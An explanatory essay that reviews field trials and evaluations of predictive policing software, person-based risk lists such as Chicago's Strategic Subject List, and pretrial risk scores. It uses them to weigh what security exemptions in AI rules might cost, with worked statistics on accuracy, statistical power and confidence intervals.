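# What the evidence on predictive policing teaches about security exemptions in AI rules

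## What are predictive policing, risk scores and security exemptions?

Predictive policing uses past data and a statistical rule to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. American police departments began trying it after about 2009. Courts use a similar tool, the risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial. The term "predictive policing" has since gone out of fashion and many of the early programmes have ended, but the practice continues. *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop held by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes predictive analytics as a common part of everyday police systems.

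A security exemption frees an agency, such as a police force or an intelligence service, from a rule that would otherwise apply to it. Governments that write rules for AI have to decide how many of these exemptions to grant. In one security field, policing and the courts, officials have used AI for more than a decade and researchers have sometimes measured the results. That record can inform governments' decisions about exemptions.

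### Three families of tools

Place-based prediction is software that forecasts where and when crime will be reported, so that commanders can send patrols there. It relies on the fact that crime clusters. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a Seattle study that found half of all reported incidents over 14 years on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Police knew about this clustering long before they had software, and hot spots policing, which means extra patrols at small places with a lot of past crime, needs only a map. The best-known product, PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021), added a forecast that changed every day. It adapted an idea from seismology. A burglary temporarily raises the chance of another nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. PredPol therefore gives each small square of the city a risk estimate that combines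 its long-run crime level with a temporary increase from recent crimes.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, describes how predictive policing worked in Los Angeles in 2011–2013. At four each morning the software refitted its model to the previous 365 days of crime reports (address, date, time and type of crime) and ranked squares of 150 by 150 metres. Before a shift, the patrol commander printed a report for the officers from a web page. The report had a map with twenty boxes and a list of the nearest cross-streets, but no information about particular people. Officers were to use their spare time to "get in the box" and police what they saw.

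Person-based prediction uses software or a scoring rule to rank individuals by their estimated chance of committing a crime or being the victim of one. Chicago's police department ran the most famous example, the Strategic Subject List, in successive versions from 2012. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a page that accompanies the published data, the score ran from 0 to 500 and expressed a person's probability of being in a shooting, as victim or offender. One version used eight attributes, including age at the latest arrest, past gunshot injuries, gang affiliation, and arrests for violence, drugs or weapons. It did not use race or sex.

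According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the models scored everyone whom police had arrested at least once in the preceding four years, for anything, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score. Officers could see the scores on a dashboard open to the whole department and in the application they used to map crime. From March 2015, police also wrote scores into the narrative part of arrest reports, where outside agencies with access to those reports could read them.

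A person-based tool can be much cruder than that. Los Angeles police gave people five points each for a violent crime on their record, gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for each contact with the police. Officers then received bulletins on their laptops about the people with the highest scores. One specialist quoted in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) thought it debatable whether a point total like this, combined with officers' judgment, is prediction technology. The distinction hardly matters for regulation, because a list that sends an officer to someone's door has the same effect on that person whether a neural network produced it or a clerk added up the points by hand.

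A court risk score goes to a judge. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known American example, assigns points to nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. The formula converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the guide from the project that supports the tool. The nine facts do not include race or income.

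The *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment*, a sample form from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, shows what a judge sees. The invented defendant, arrested in April 2026 for trespass and theft, has an earlier misdemeanour conviction and has served a sentence. He scores 2 for failure to appear and 3 for new criminal activity, with no violence flag. The form converts these scores into a 90% chance of appearing, a 75% chance of staying free of arrest and a 96% chance of staying free of a violent arrest. The form's suggested release condition is "Pretrial Monitoring Level 1, Passive". This comes from a table that local officials draw up, and the judge can choose a different one.

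### Crime and recorded crime

The Montana form has a line for "new criminal activity", but that line estimates the likelihood of arrest. All three families of tools have the same mismatch. Developers train and test them on police and court records, so the tools forecast the crime recorded in police databases, which depends on what victims report and what officers look for.

Many crimes never reach police records. The US government surveys a sample of residents every year about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, almost half of violent victimisations in 2024 were reported to the police. The share was 73% for robbery, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape or sexual assault. A map drawn from police records will therefore show robbery fairly well and rape badly. Drug possession has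 no victim to report it, so records of it mostly show where officers searched.

Police data also depend on how crimes are recorded. ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimates from its own survey that violence in England and Wales fell by 36% in the decade to June 2026. Police counts of violent offences rose steeply over roughly the same years, mainly because forces got better at recording them. ONS concludes that changes in recording have made the police figures "better indicators of police activity than crime trends". It still prefers police data for homicide, weapons offences and robbery, because household interviews capture these crimes poorly or not at all.

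This dependence on police activity can create a feedback loop. Predictions send police to a place, police record more crime there, and those records strengthen the prediction. The Los Angeles point system had this loop built in, because a stop by an officer added a point to the score that had prompted the stop. Burglary data is less prone to the problem because householders tend to report break-ins whether or not police were nearby.

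### Accurate prediction and prevented crime

A vendor who says that predictive policing software "works" may mean that crime occurred where the software forecast it, or that crime fell because police had the forecast. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. For example, software could flag the same corner every night because it is known for car theft. Its forecasts would be very accurate, but they would not prevent any thefts if patrols were already passing that corner.

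Success at prevention can make a forecast look wrong. If an officer drives to a box and no crime occurs there, the forecast may have been mistaken or the officer's presence may have put somebody off, and the data don't show which. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, avoided this problem by using records from Plainfield, New Jersey, where the police had bought Geolitica but hardly ever acted on it. Its reporters discarded the 129 predictions, out of 23,760, where an officer had visited the box, and tested the rest against crime reports. Few matched a reported crime. This tested the forecasts' accuracy without patrols affecting the result, but it did not measure what patrols would have achieved.

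Most research on place-based prediction is limited to past data. Lee, Bradford and Posch's *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) covers 161 studies, and only six of them tested a prediction programme on real streets. How agencies act on a prediction matters even more with person-based tools. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that the track record of these tools depends almost entirely on it.

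### How to read an evaluation

To show that a programme prevented crime, a researcher has to estimate how much crime there would have been without it. The usual way is to compare the places, people or days that got the programme with a control group of similar ones that did not. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the programme at random, so apart from the programme itself, the groups differ only by chance.

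The Los Angeles trial of PredPol randomly assigned each day to the software or to a police analyst. CrimeSolutions reports that the analyst and the algorithm each drew a map of boxes, identical in appearance, and a random number generator picked which map officers would carry for the next 24 hours. Neither the officers nor their commanders knew whose map they had. The trial shows why readers should always ask what the control group received. Control days also had directed patrols, to boxes the analyst had chosen, so the trial tested whether the software picks places better than an analyst, but not whether sending patrols to boxes works better than ordinary policing.

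Chance can affect results even in a randomised study, and researchers use a confidence interval to show how much. They calculate a 95% confidence interval with a method that, over many repeated studies, would capture the true value 95 times in 100. Loosely, the interval is the set of effects that the data have not ruled out. If the interval for a change in crime includes zero, the change could be chance. Even a fall that looks large can fail this test. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, put violent victimisation in the United States at 25.7 per 1,000 people, down from 28.7 a year earlier. They do not mark this drop of about a tenth as statistically significant.

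Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Small studies of crime have very little statistical power. If a patrol zone normally has ten burglaries during a study, and burglaries happen independently of one another, chance alone will typically move that count by about three in either direction (the square root of ten). A programme that prevented three of the ten would therefore produce a drop that could easily be due to chance, and a trial comparing this zone with one control zone would detect the effect perhaps one time in ten. With a thousand burglaries and the same 30% effect, chance would move the count by about thirty while the programme prevented three hundred, so the effect would be easy to detect.

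Real trials have been close to the small end of this range. In one Philadelphia experiment, a 31% fall in property crime amounted to three crimes over three months, according to the National Academies. So a small trial that finds no significant effect, or a large percentage fall in crime, is weak evidence about whether a tool works.

Policing may also displace crime, moving it to another place or time instead of preventing it. A burglar who sees a patrol car may walk two streets over. Researchers check for this by counting crime around the treated area as well as inside it, but only three of the six street-level studies in the review by Lee and colleagues did so. Both counts cover only recorded crime, so a programme that reduced crime could appear to increase it if extra officers noticed offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

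### Five types of exemption

Exemptions differ in how much of a law they remove. The examples below are additions to an imaginary law. That law bans live face recognition in public places and requires every organisation using AI for serious decisions to test its systems and publish the results.

| Type | What it does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Puts a whole field outside the law | "This Act does not apply to AI used for national security." |
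| Conditional exception | Permits a banned or restricted use if stated conditions are met | "Police may use live face recognition to find a kidnapped child if a judge approves." |
| Waiver | Lets an official excuse one system or agency from a requirement | "The minister may excuse a border-screening system from testing for one year." |
| Transparency exemption | Removes the duty to publish or register, and leaves other duties in place | "Police must test their systems but need not publish the results." |
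| Delayed start | Sets a later date of application for certain agencies or systems | "These duties bind hospitals from 2027 and police from 2031." |

The types also differ in the records they leave for later checks. A conditional exception of this kind produces a judge's order, and a waiver produces a decision with an official's name on it, if someone keeps the file. Under a transparency exemption, test results exist but outsiders cannot see them. A scope exclusion may leave no record, because the law does not require an excluded agency to keep one.

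### From police software to AI rules

Getting from studies of police software to a view about AI exemptions takes two inferences, and each could fail.

Studies of predictive policing mostly measure whether a tool reduced crime or treated groups unequally. A tool can fail even when every document about it is public, so the record counts against exemptions only if it shows that testing or disclosure would have caught the fault, or ended the programme, sooner. Many police tools also had no rule to be exempt from. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, made a comparison with medicine. Regulators weigh a drug's costs and benefits before they approve it, she said, while policing technologies are generally deployed without any such review. These cases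 are still informative, because an agency with no rule is in much the same practical position as one with a full exemption, but the evidence is less direct than one would like.

The other inference is from policing to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. Chicago's score had eight inputs and one output, whereas a general-purpose model takes on open-ended tasks and its inputs can't be briefly listed. The attacks that intelligence agencies try to prevent are also much rarer than burglaries, which makes the problem of statistical power far worse. But much of what the Chicago Office of Inspector General criticised had little to do with the mathematics, and an agency could make the same mistakes with a much better model. The department had not trained its commanders properly, it let scores go stale for more than two years, and four successive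 versions of the model went without any evaluation.

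## Did sending police to predicted places reduce crime?

Much of the evidence comes from three American field trials, in Los Angeles (2011–2013), Shreveport, Louisiana (2012), and Philadelphia (2015–2016). Only the Los Angeles researchers reported a statistically significant fall in crime over a whole trial, and their figure does not come from the trial's randomized comparison. All three trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. A much larger body of research on hot spots policing finds that extra patrols at high-crime places prevent some crime. None of the three trials shows that directing patrols with forecasting software works better than using a good crime map.

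### How the aftershock model makes a forecast

The software in the Los Angeles trial was the aftershock model behind PredPol. For each box on the map it estimates a rate, meaning the number of crimes to expect there per day:

rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω·exp(−ω × days since that crime)

The background rate comes from the past year's crime. The rest of the formula is the temporary increase from each crime, which is largest immediately afterwards and then fades. θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω (omega) sets how quickly the increase fades.

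Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every fifty days, and that θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A single burglary there two days ago adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.025. The total is about 0.045 a day, more than double the usual rate. The increase halves every seven days, so after a month the rate is nearly back to normal.

No one can see whether a burglary is an aftershock, so the software estimates this from the data. It starts with guesses for θ, ω and the background rates, and uses them to calculate the probability that an earlier crime triggered each later one. If a second burglary happened in our box today, that probability would be 0.025 divided by 0.045, or about 56%. The software then recalculates θ, ω and the background rates from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

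The model does not account for patrols. If an officer scares off a burglar, the software records only the absence of a crime and lowers its estimate for that place. The developers suggested adding patrol times and locations to later versions.

Even in our box, where the risk has just doubled, there is a 96% chance that no burglary will happen today. Burglary is rare at the scale of a city block, which makes these forecasts hard to judge and their effects hard to measure.

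### Were the software's boxes better than an analyst's?

Sending police to predicted places reduced crime fairly consistently. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), by Mohler, Short and colleagues, first compared an algorithm's forecasts with an analyst's in silent tests, where officers did not act on the forecasts. In Maidstone, in the English county of Kent, 9.8% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's forecast boxes and 6.8% inside the analyst's. In nearby Sevenoaks, the shares were 6.8% and 4.0%. Boxes placed at random would have caught about 0.1% in either town. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm caught 4.7% and the analyst 2.1%, against 1.0% for random boxes.

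The algorithm remained more accurate than the analysts in the field. Across three Los Angeles divisions, 81 of 1,938 crimes (4.2%) fell in the predicted boxes on days when officers carried the algorithm's map, compared with 44 of 2,015 (2.2%) on days when they carried the analyst's. The algorithm also saved labour, because the Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two hours a day on their boxes and the Kent analyst spent three to four.

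But the Los Angeles analysts whom the software beat mostly put their boxes on clusters of crimes from the past few days, and in Southwest their hit rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a plain map of the last seven days' crimes. Only 27% of the analysts' boxes were in the same place the next day. The algorithm was known for forecasts that changed every day, yet it kept 97% of its boxes from one day to the next, and 62% were still there after thirty days. Much of its advantage may have come from using a year of data where the analysts used a week. Hot spots studies commonly choose their places from one or two years of records, but the field trial had no arm in which officers carried a map like that.

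The result in Plainfield, New Jersey, looks much worse. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that fewer than half a percent of 23,631 unpatrolled predictions matched a recorded crime of the predicted type. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary, even though the reporters slightly enlarged the predicted areas in the company's favor.

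These hit rates are weaker evidence against the software than they seem, because it issued about 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the types it was forecasting. Even if all 336 of those crimes had occurred in predicted boxes, only about 1.4% of the boxes would have contained one. The Los Angeles trial, which the company's founders presented as a success, also had a low hit rate. On algorithm days officers received roughly 9,000 boxes in total, and 81 crimes occurred in them, so about 99 boxes in 100 were empty.

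A fairer measure of accuracy is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which in Plainfield was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup thought this figure less useful because the product was meant to tell officers where to go, and a commander cannot do much with 80 boxes a day that each cover a shift of more than eleven hours. That objection is reasonable, but it applies to how the company packaged the forecasts as much as to the model.

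Plainfield also shows that a customer's endorsement can be unreliable. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and loved the "successes", but city police officials told The Markup that they had never used the system to direct patrols. In Elgin, Illinois, officers told their chief they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

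### Where the 7.4% figure comes from

Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the algorithm's map cut crime by 7.4%. This is the most favourable result from the three trials.

Because the map officers carried each day was chosen at random, comparing crime on days with one map and days with the other tests whether the choice of map affected it. The paper's tables contain the numbers needed for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles across each whole division.

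| Division | Crimes per day with the algorithm's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 (62 days) | 5.60 (62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 (70 days) | 8.93 (82 days) |
| Southwest | 8.38 (117 days) | 8.43 (117 days) |
| All three | 7.78 (249 days) | 7.91 (261 days) |

The Southwest row in the table above uses the full count of 986 crimes on analyst days. The paper's main totals leave out shifts in which the analyst drew fewer than twenty boxes, which lowers that count to 936. With the lower count, the overall figures become 7.78 for the algorithm and 7.72 for the analyst, which reverses their order.

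Either way, there was almost no difference. After adjusting for the uneven mix of days, crime was about 1% lower with the algorithm. If crimes occur independently, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6% in either direction.

The 7.4% comes from a different calculation. Officers spent more time in the boxes on some days than on others, and Mohler and colleagues estimated how crime varied with those minutes. On algorithm days, every extra thousand minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, that works out to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, which is 7.4% of the 58.2 crimes their model predicts for a week with no patrol in the boxes.

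The figure compares patrolling the boxes with leaving them alone, although CrimeSolutions presents it as a comparison of the algorithm with the analyst. On analyst days the slope was about half as steep and was not significant. The algorithm's slope was significant, but that does not show it did better than the analyst, because the gap between the two slopes is about half a crime per thousand minutes, with a margin of error of about 1.3 crimes either way.

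A more basic problem is that the experiment randomized which map officers received but not how many minutes they spent patrolling the boxes. On days with more crime, officers answer more calls and have less time for the boxes, so those days would show fewer patrol minutes and more crime even if patrols deterred nobody. Mohler and colleagues infer from the length of the stops that new calls cut them short.

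The claimed 7.4% reduction is also hard to reconcile with how little crime the boxes held. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes held only 4.7% of the division's crime when nobody was acting on them, so officers could have prevented every crime in the boxes and still not reached 7.4%. Most of the claimed reduction must therefore have happened outside them. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours and commit no crime anywhere. That could well happen, but the crime that the researchers could observe in the boxes hardly changed. The algorithm's Southwest boxes had 46 crimes on days when officers carried the other map and 38 on days when they carried the algorithm's map.

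Those numbers also give a rough idea of how much crime better boxes could prevent. The algorithm's boxes held 2.6 percentage points more of Southwest's crime than the analyst's did. If patrols prevent about a sixth of the crime in the boxes they visit, as the fall from 4.7% to 3.9% would imply, then switching from the analyst to the algorithm prevents an extra 0.4% of the division's crime. A trial that counts crime across whole divisions would need something like 100,000 days in each arm to detect that reliably, and this one had about 250. The gain could be larger and easier to detect if patrols also deter crime outside the boxes. It could also be larger than the trial suggests if a patrol's effect lasts into the next day, because the effects of algorithm days would then carry over into analyst days, and vice versa.

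Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol. Three more sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces involved. The paper discloses the company ties in its acknowledgements. Choosing the map at random and concealing the choice protects the trial quite well against bias in the data, but not against bias in choosing which result to put in the abstract. The same slope produced a projected saving of $17 million a year for Los Angeles, again compared with no patrol in the boxes.

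Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020. The department's inspector general had found too little data to show that it reduced crime, according to the R Street Institute.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Neither of these trials tested PredPol. Shreveport's police department built its own statistical model, which estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month in each block-sized, 400-foot square. The map showed squares above 40% in orange and those above 60% in red. In the department's own tests, more than half of later property crimes had happened in the highlighted squares.

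RAND, a US research organisation, published its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* in 2014. The experiment ran for seven months in six districts. The researchers report that similar districts were grouped together and randomly assigned within each group. Three districts received the predictive maps and overtime money to patrol the highlighted squares. The other three also had overtime patrols, but sent them to places where property crimes had recently clustered. As in Los Angeles, the experiment compared the software with another way of choosing hot spots.

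Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the predictive maps and by about 24 without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 crimes had a margin of error of about plus or minus 105. RAND estimated the trial's statistical power at 0.1 to 0.3, below the usual target of at least 0.8, and calculated that the trial could detect only a drop in crime of about 30% or more.

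The districts also ran the programme differently. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree what officers should do in the highlighted squares, but the meetings never took place. One command sent out pairs of officers who stopped people for minor violations, checked them for serious criminal records and asked about local burglaries. The other concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its officers also had to answer ordinary calls. Patrol time fell from 1,316 hours in July to 351 in December, as officers became ill, went on leave or lost interest.

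RAND's researchers warn against relying on one result from Shreveport. In the first four months, property crime in the two districts of the more active command fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. The researchers found this result in a follow-up search through many possible comparisons, and the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years, when there was no programme. Crime in the two districts also stayed down in September, after the patrol hours had more than halved.

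The R Street Institute reports that crime in Atlanta fell by 8% and 9% in two zones that piloted PredPol in 2013 and rose in the zones without it. The same caution applies here, because crime in two zones can change differently from crime in the rest of a city for reasons unrelated to the software.

The Shreveport officers' comments may be as informative as the statistics. On patrol ride-alongs, RAND staff heard officers look at a new map and say they already knew where the hot spots were. The highlighted squares barely changed from month to month. Officers thought the programme's value was the extra time it gave them to talk to residents and gather information, time they could have had without a forecast.

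In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) took for granted that software could find risky places and tested what police should do there. Their software, HunchLab, from the Philadelphia company Azavea, drew on crime records, census data and features such as bus stops and schools. They randomly divided twenty police districts into four groups of five. In one group, commanders told officers at roll call which squares the software predicted to be risky. In another, a marked police car also patrolled those squares and did little else. A third group used an unmarked car in the same way. The last group carried on as usual, without the software.

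The first phase, in the summer of 2015, targeted property crime during the day. Districts with marked cars had 31% less property crime in the target areas than the control districts. This figure is widely cited, but its 95% interval runs from 73% less crime to 78% more. The other two groups had slightly more property crime than the control districts, with intervals just as wide.

The 31% fall could be chance because the counts were small. The five control districts together recorded 68 property crimes in their target areas during the experimental shifts, or about 14 each. The fall therefore came to only three or four crimes per district, even though a car was out for eight hours a day for three months. Ratcliffe and colleagues doubted that this would show up in citywide crime. Property crime was also about 40% lower in the marked-car districts in the eight hours after each shift. If that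 difference is real, it suggests that burglars were not simply waiting for the car to leave, but it could also be chance.

The second phase targeted violent crime on winter evenings. Crime was 24% higher with marked cars and 56% higher in the districts that only had briefings. This does not show that police cars cause violence. The control districts had only 24 violent crimes in their target areas in three months, so a few incidents could produce either number. But anyone who quotes the 31% as proof that the method works needs to explain why the 24% does not count against it.

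Some features of the trial put the software at a disadvantage. It had to pick three squares in every district each day, including quiet districts where there was often no crime to predict. On about 40% of days, a control district had no property crime during the shift. The researchers also agreed to shuffle the choice of squares a little, because officers in another city had found returning to the same place boring. Each 500-foot square was about one city block, and officers on Philadelphia's one-way streets kept having to drive out of it, so the researchers also measured crime in the surrounding squares.

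*Was the pope to blame*, a follow-up article on the experiment, is about statistical power. The title alludes to Pope Francis's visit to the city between the two phases. Forecasts for smaller boxes and shorter shifts sound more precise, but they cover fewer crimes, which makes it harder to tell whether the forecasts helped.

### Hot spots policing without the software

Ordinary hot spots policing is the natural benchmark for predictive software, and the evidence on it is much better. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies containing 78 tests, and 27 of the studies were randomised trials. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised trials, but it remained statistically significant. Where researchers checked whether crime had moved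 to the surrounding streets, they more often found that it had fallen there too.

These studies mostly compared hot spots patrols with routine policing. They covered traditional patrols, crackdowns and efforts to fix whatever was attracting crime to a place, so they don't show that every version works. A few of the newer studies found no effect, an increase in crime or some displacement. Only one study included a formal cost-benefit analysis.

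The Philadelphia trial compared predictive policing with ordinary policing, and the estimated effect of marked cars on property crime was in the direction that hot spots research would lead one to expect. In Los Angeles and Shreveport, both the treatment and control groups sent patrols to places with recent crime, and neither trial showed a clear difference between them. Together, these results are roughly what one would expect if the patrols reduced crime and the method of choosing the places mattered much less.

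Reviews differ over what counts as predictive policing. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, a 2024 review, covered 161 studies, of which only six took place on real streets. It left out tools that run on police data alone, which excludes products like PredPol, and the Los Angeles trial is not among the six. The six include a trial in Lowell, Massachusetts, that picked places from emergency calls and officers' judgement, and a traffic enforcement scheme in Nashville for which the review found no information on a control group. Another, in Cardiff, used hospital data on assaults to guide police.

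The reviewers count five of the six as showing some effectiveness. They include Philadelphia, where they call the 31% fall significant, although Ratcliffe and colleagues say it was not. The R Street Institute describes all six as randomised studies that accounted for displacement, but only three checked for it. Despite their count, the reviewers concluded that the evidence does not yet show that this kind of policing works, and they suspected that journals were publishing mostly favourable results. Of 134 studies that tested a forecasting model on past data, 130 reported that it performed well.

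The review also gives only a partial view of Europe, because it covered only studies published in English up to September 2022. It quotes Dutch and French officials who hoped that prediction would help them put officers where they were most needed. The Kent test is European evidence that an algorithm can forecast better than an analyst, but it does not show whether the forecasts would have reduced crime, because Kent police did not deploy them.

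The best case for prediction comes from risk terrain modelling, which aims to explain why a place is dangerous. The method, developed by researchers at Rutgers University, identifies features of the landscape, such as vacant lots or liquor stores, that tend to go with crime. In Newark it linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green space. According to the R Street Institute, evaluations in several American cities found that crime fell where agencies acted on these maps. Because the agencies tailored their response to each place, it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. The method is public, however, so any city can check how it works.

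### The tools have changed since the trials

Little of the software in these trials is still on sale in the form that researchers tested. ShotSpotter, best known for gunshot detectors, bought HunchLab in 2018 and rebranded it. By the time the Philadelphia researchers wrote up their results, the logs showing which variables had driven the forecasts were gone. In 2023 *Wired* reported that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, would close at the end of the year. ShotSpotter, now named SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime prediction code. Shreveport's analysts had made their maps by hand, and RAND judged that the department could not have kept this up for much more than six months.

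A police chief choosing a product today therefore has to rely on old trials of other companies' software. More than a decade after Los Angeles began its trial, a speaker at the workshop reported in the National Academies' 2025 proceedings still recommended randomised trials to test whether place-based models work in the field.

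## Did police lists of high-risk people reduce violence?

No independent evaluation has shown that a police risk-scoring list reduced violence. The evidence is thinner than for predicted places, because nobody ran a randomised trial of the three best-known American lists, in Chicago, Los Angeles and Pasco County, Florida. Los Angeles police often put people on the list with little use of prediction. Chicago's forecast was much better than chance, but officers had no useful plan for acting on it. In Pasco County, deputies harassed the people on the list and their families. Programmes that offer high-risk people help along with a warning have a better record, although police and community groups usually pick those people by hand.

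### How police build a list

Building such a list means choosing which facts count, how much weight each one gets, and where to put the cut-off. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by RAND researchers, explains that the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List used only two facts, both about who had been arrested with whom. These were a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. If police once arrested Adam with Ben, and somebody later murdered Ben, Adam has a first-degree link. Carl, whom police arrested with Adam but never with Ben, has a second-degree link.

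The model counted each person's links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the predicted risk of being murdered by more than the one before, so people with many links had predicted odds thousands of times those of the general public. The evaluators suspected that the shape of the curve partly explained these odds, and the highest score became "500+". Police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of the city's 22 districts, plus everyone at 500+. Headquarters staff then changed some of the names using their own intelligence, which left 426 people. Their average age was 23, and police had already arrested them about 19 times each.

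In Los Angeles, police used the point system described earlier to list the twelve highest scorers in each police area. Each area had a list of the same length however dangerous it was, so being listed shows only that a person scored higher than others in the same area.

Pasco's sheriff gave people points for being suspects and for arrests, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. Scores also rose for anyone who appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names, and analysts picked 100 of them by hand.

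### Why most people on a list never shoot anyone or get shot

Murder is rare enough that a list can beat chance many times over and still consist almost entirely of people whom nobody will kill. In the year after Chicago police issued their list, in March 2013, 405 people died by homicide in a city of about 2.7 million. That is about 1 resident in 6,700. Two multiplications show what a list can achieve:

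share of the list killed = citywide rate × how many times riskier than average the listed people are

share of all victims on the list = share of the population on the list × the same multiple

People on Chicago's list were about 47 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, whose risk was about 1 in 6,700. That put their risk at about 0.7%, or three of the 426 people listed. Because the list covered only about 1 resident in 6,300, those three people made up only about 0.7% of the 405 victims. Figures from Saunders and colleagues show that the other 402 victims were not on the list.

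| Group | People | Killed within a year | Share of group | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% | 1% |
| Linked by arrests to a homicide victim, not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% | 16% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% | 62% |
| No arrest record | almost 2 million | 85 | under 0.01% | 21% |

Most victims belonged to large groups whose members each had a low risk. A longer list would have included more of them, but a smaller share of the people on it would have been victims. If police had added everyone in the second row, the list would have included 67 of the 405 victims, and more than 99% of the people on it would still have survived the year.

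The list looks better as a predictor of shootings because they are more common than killings. Of the 426 people, 29 (7%) were shot or arrested for a shooting within the year.

A much better model exists. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained one on Chicago police records of arrests and victims for almost 644,000 people. Among the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, Heller and colleagues report that almost 17% became gunshot victims within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. (Other drafts of the paper put the share at 13%.)

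About 85 of the 500 people on the list were shot within 18 months, which is remarkably accurate for a forecast about individuals, but about 415 were not. The average Chicagoan's risk works out at about 0.16%, which implies roughly 4,300 gunshot victims across the city over the same period. The 85 or so on the list would be about 2% of them. No plausible improvement in the model would let a list of 500 people include most of the city's gunshot victims.

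How much the 415 matter depends on what happens to them. If the city offers them jobs, it spends money on people who may not have needed the help. If officers keep coming to their homes at night, hundreds of people suffer for something that was never going to happen.

### Chicago had a forecast and no plan

Chicago police would not let researchers choose the names at random, so Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with high scorers who had been left off because of district quotas and changes made by headquarters. They gave more weight to unlisted people who resembled the listed ones in age, arrests and other records, which left a comparison group with an effective sample size of 273. Its average risk score was still lower than the listed group's, 209 against 269, so the researchers also adjusted for that.

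The method can only balance factors that appear in the records. Headquarters staff chose some names using their own intelligence. If they added people they knew to be in the middle of a feud, the list would look less effective than it was.

After a year, people on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. Their estimated odds of being shot were 20% lower, but a 95% interval calculated from the study's figures runs from about 63% lower to 75% higher. The study therefore can't rule out a useful reduction in shootings or a harmful increase.

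Police could easily have used the citywide figures to claim success. Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month after the list came out, a statistically significant drop. The researchers then reran the analysis with false start dates in each of the six months before the list came out. Every false date also produced a significant drop, of between 4.1 and 6.3 homicides a month, because homicides were already falling.

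The only significant difference between the groups was in arrests. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, a figure critics often repeat. It is based on the arrests of nine people on the list and five in the matched group. Those raw counts differ by less than a factor of two, and the rest of the difference comes from statistical adjustment.

If the effect is real, the list may have provoked shootings or helped police find suspects. The model had estimated who was likely to be a murder *victim*, but Chicago police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. This fits the finding that the extra arrests did not come from extra contact with officers.

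The researchers also looked at what police had done with the names. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at CompStat, the meetings where commanders answer to headquarters for crime in their districts. In 69% of the presentations nobody mentioned the list, and in only 19% did senior officers give any guidance. One piece of guidance was to find ways to detain listed people for longer.

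Most districts told officers to make more contact with people on the list, either at home or when they came across them. Listed people had more recorded contact with police than the comparison group. Only one of the 22 districts ran a formal programme, in which the commander and someone from a non-profit group visited people to warn them that they were at risk of being killed. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether what the other districts did amounted to a prevention strategy.

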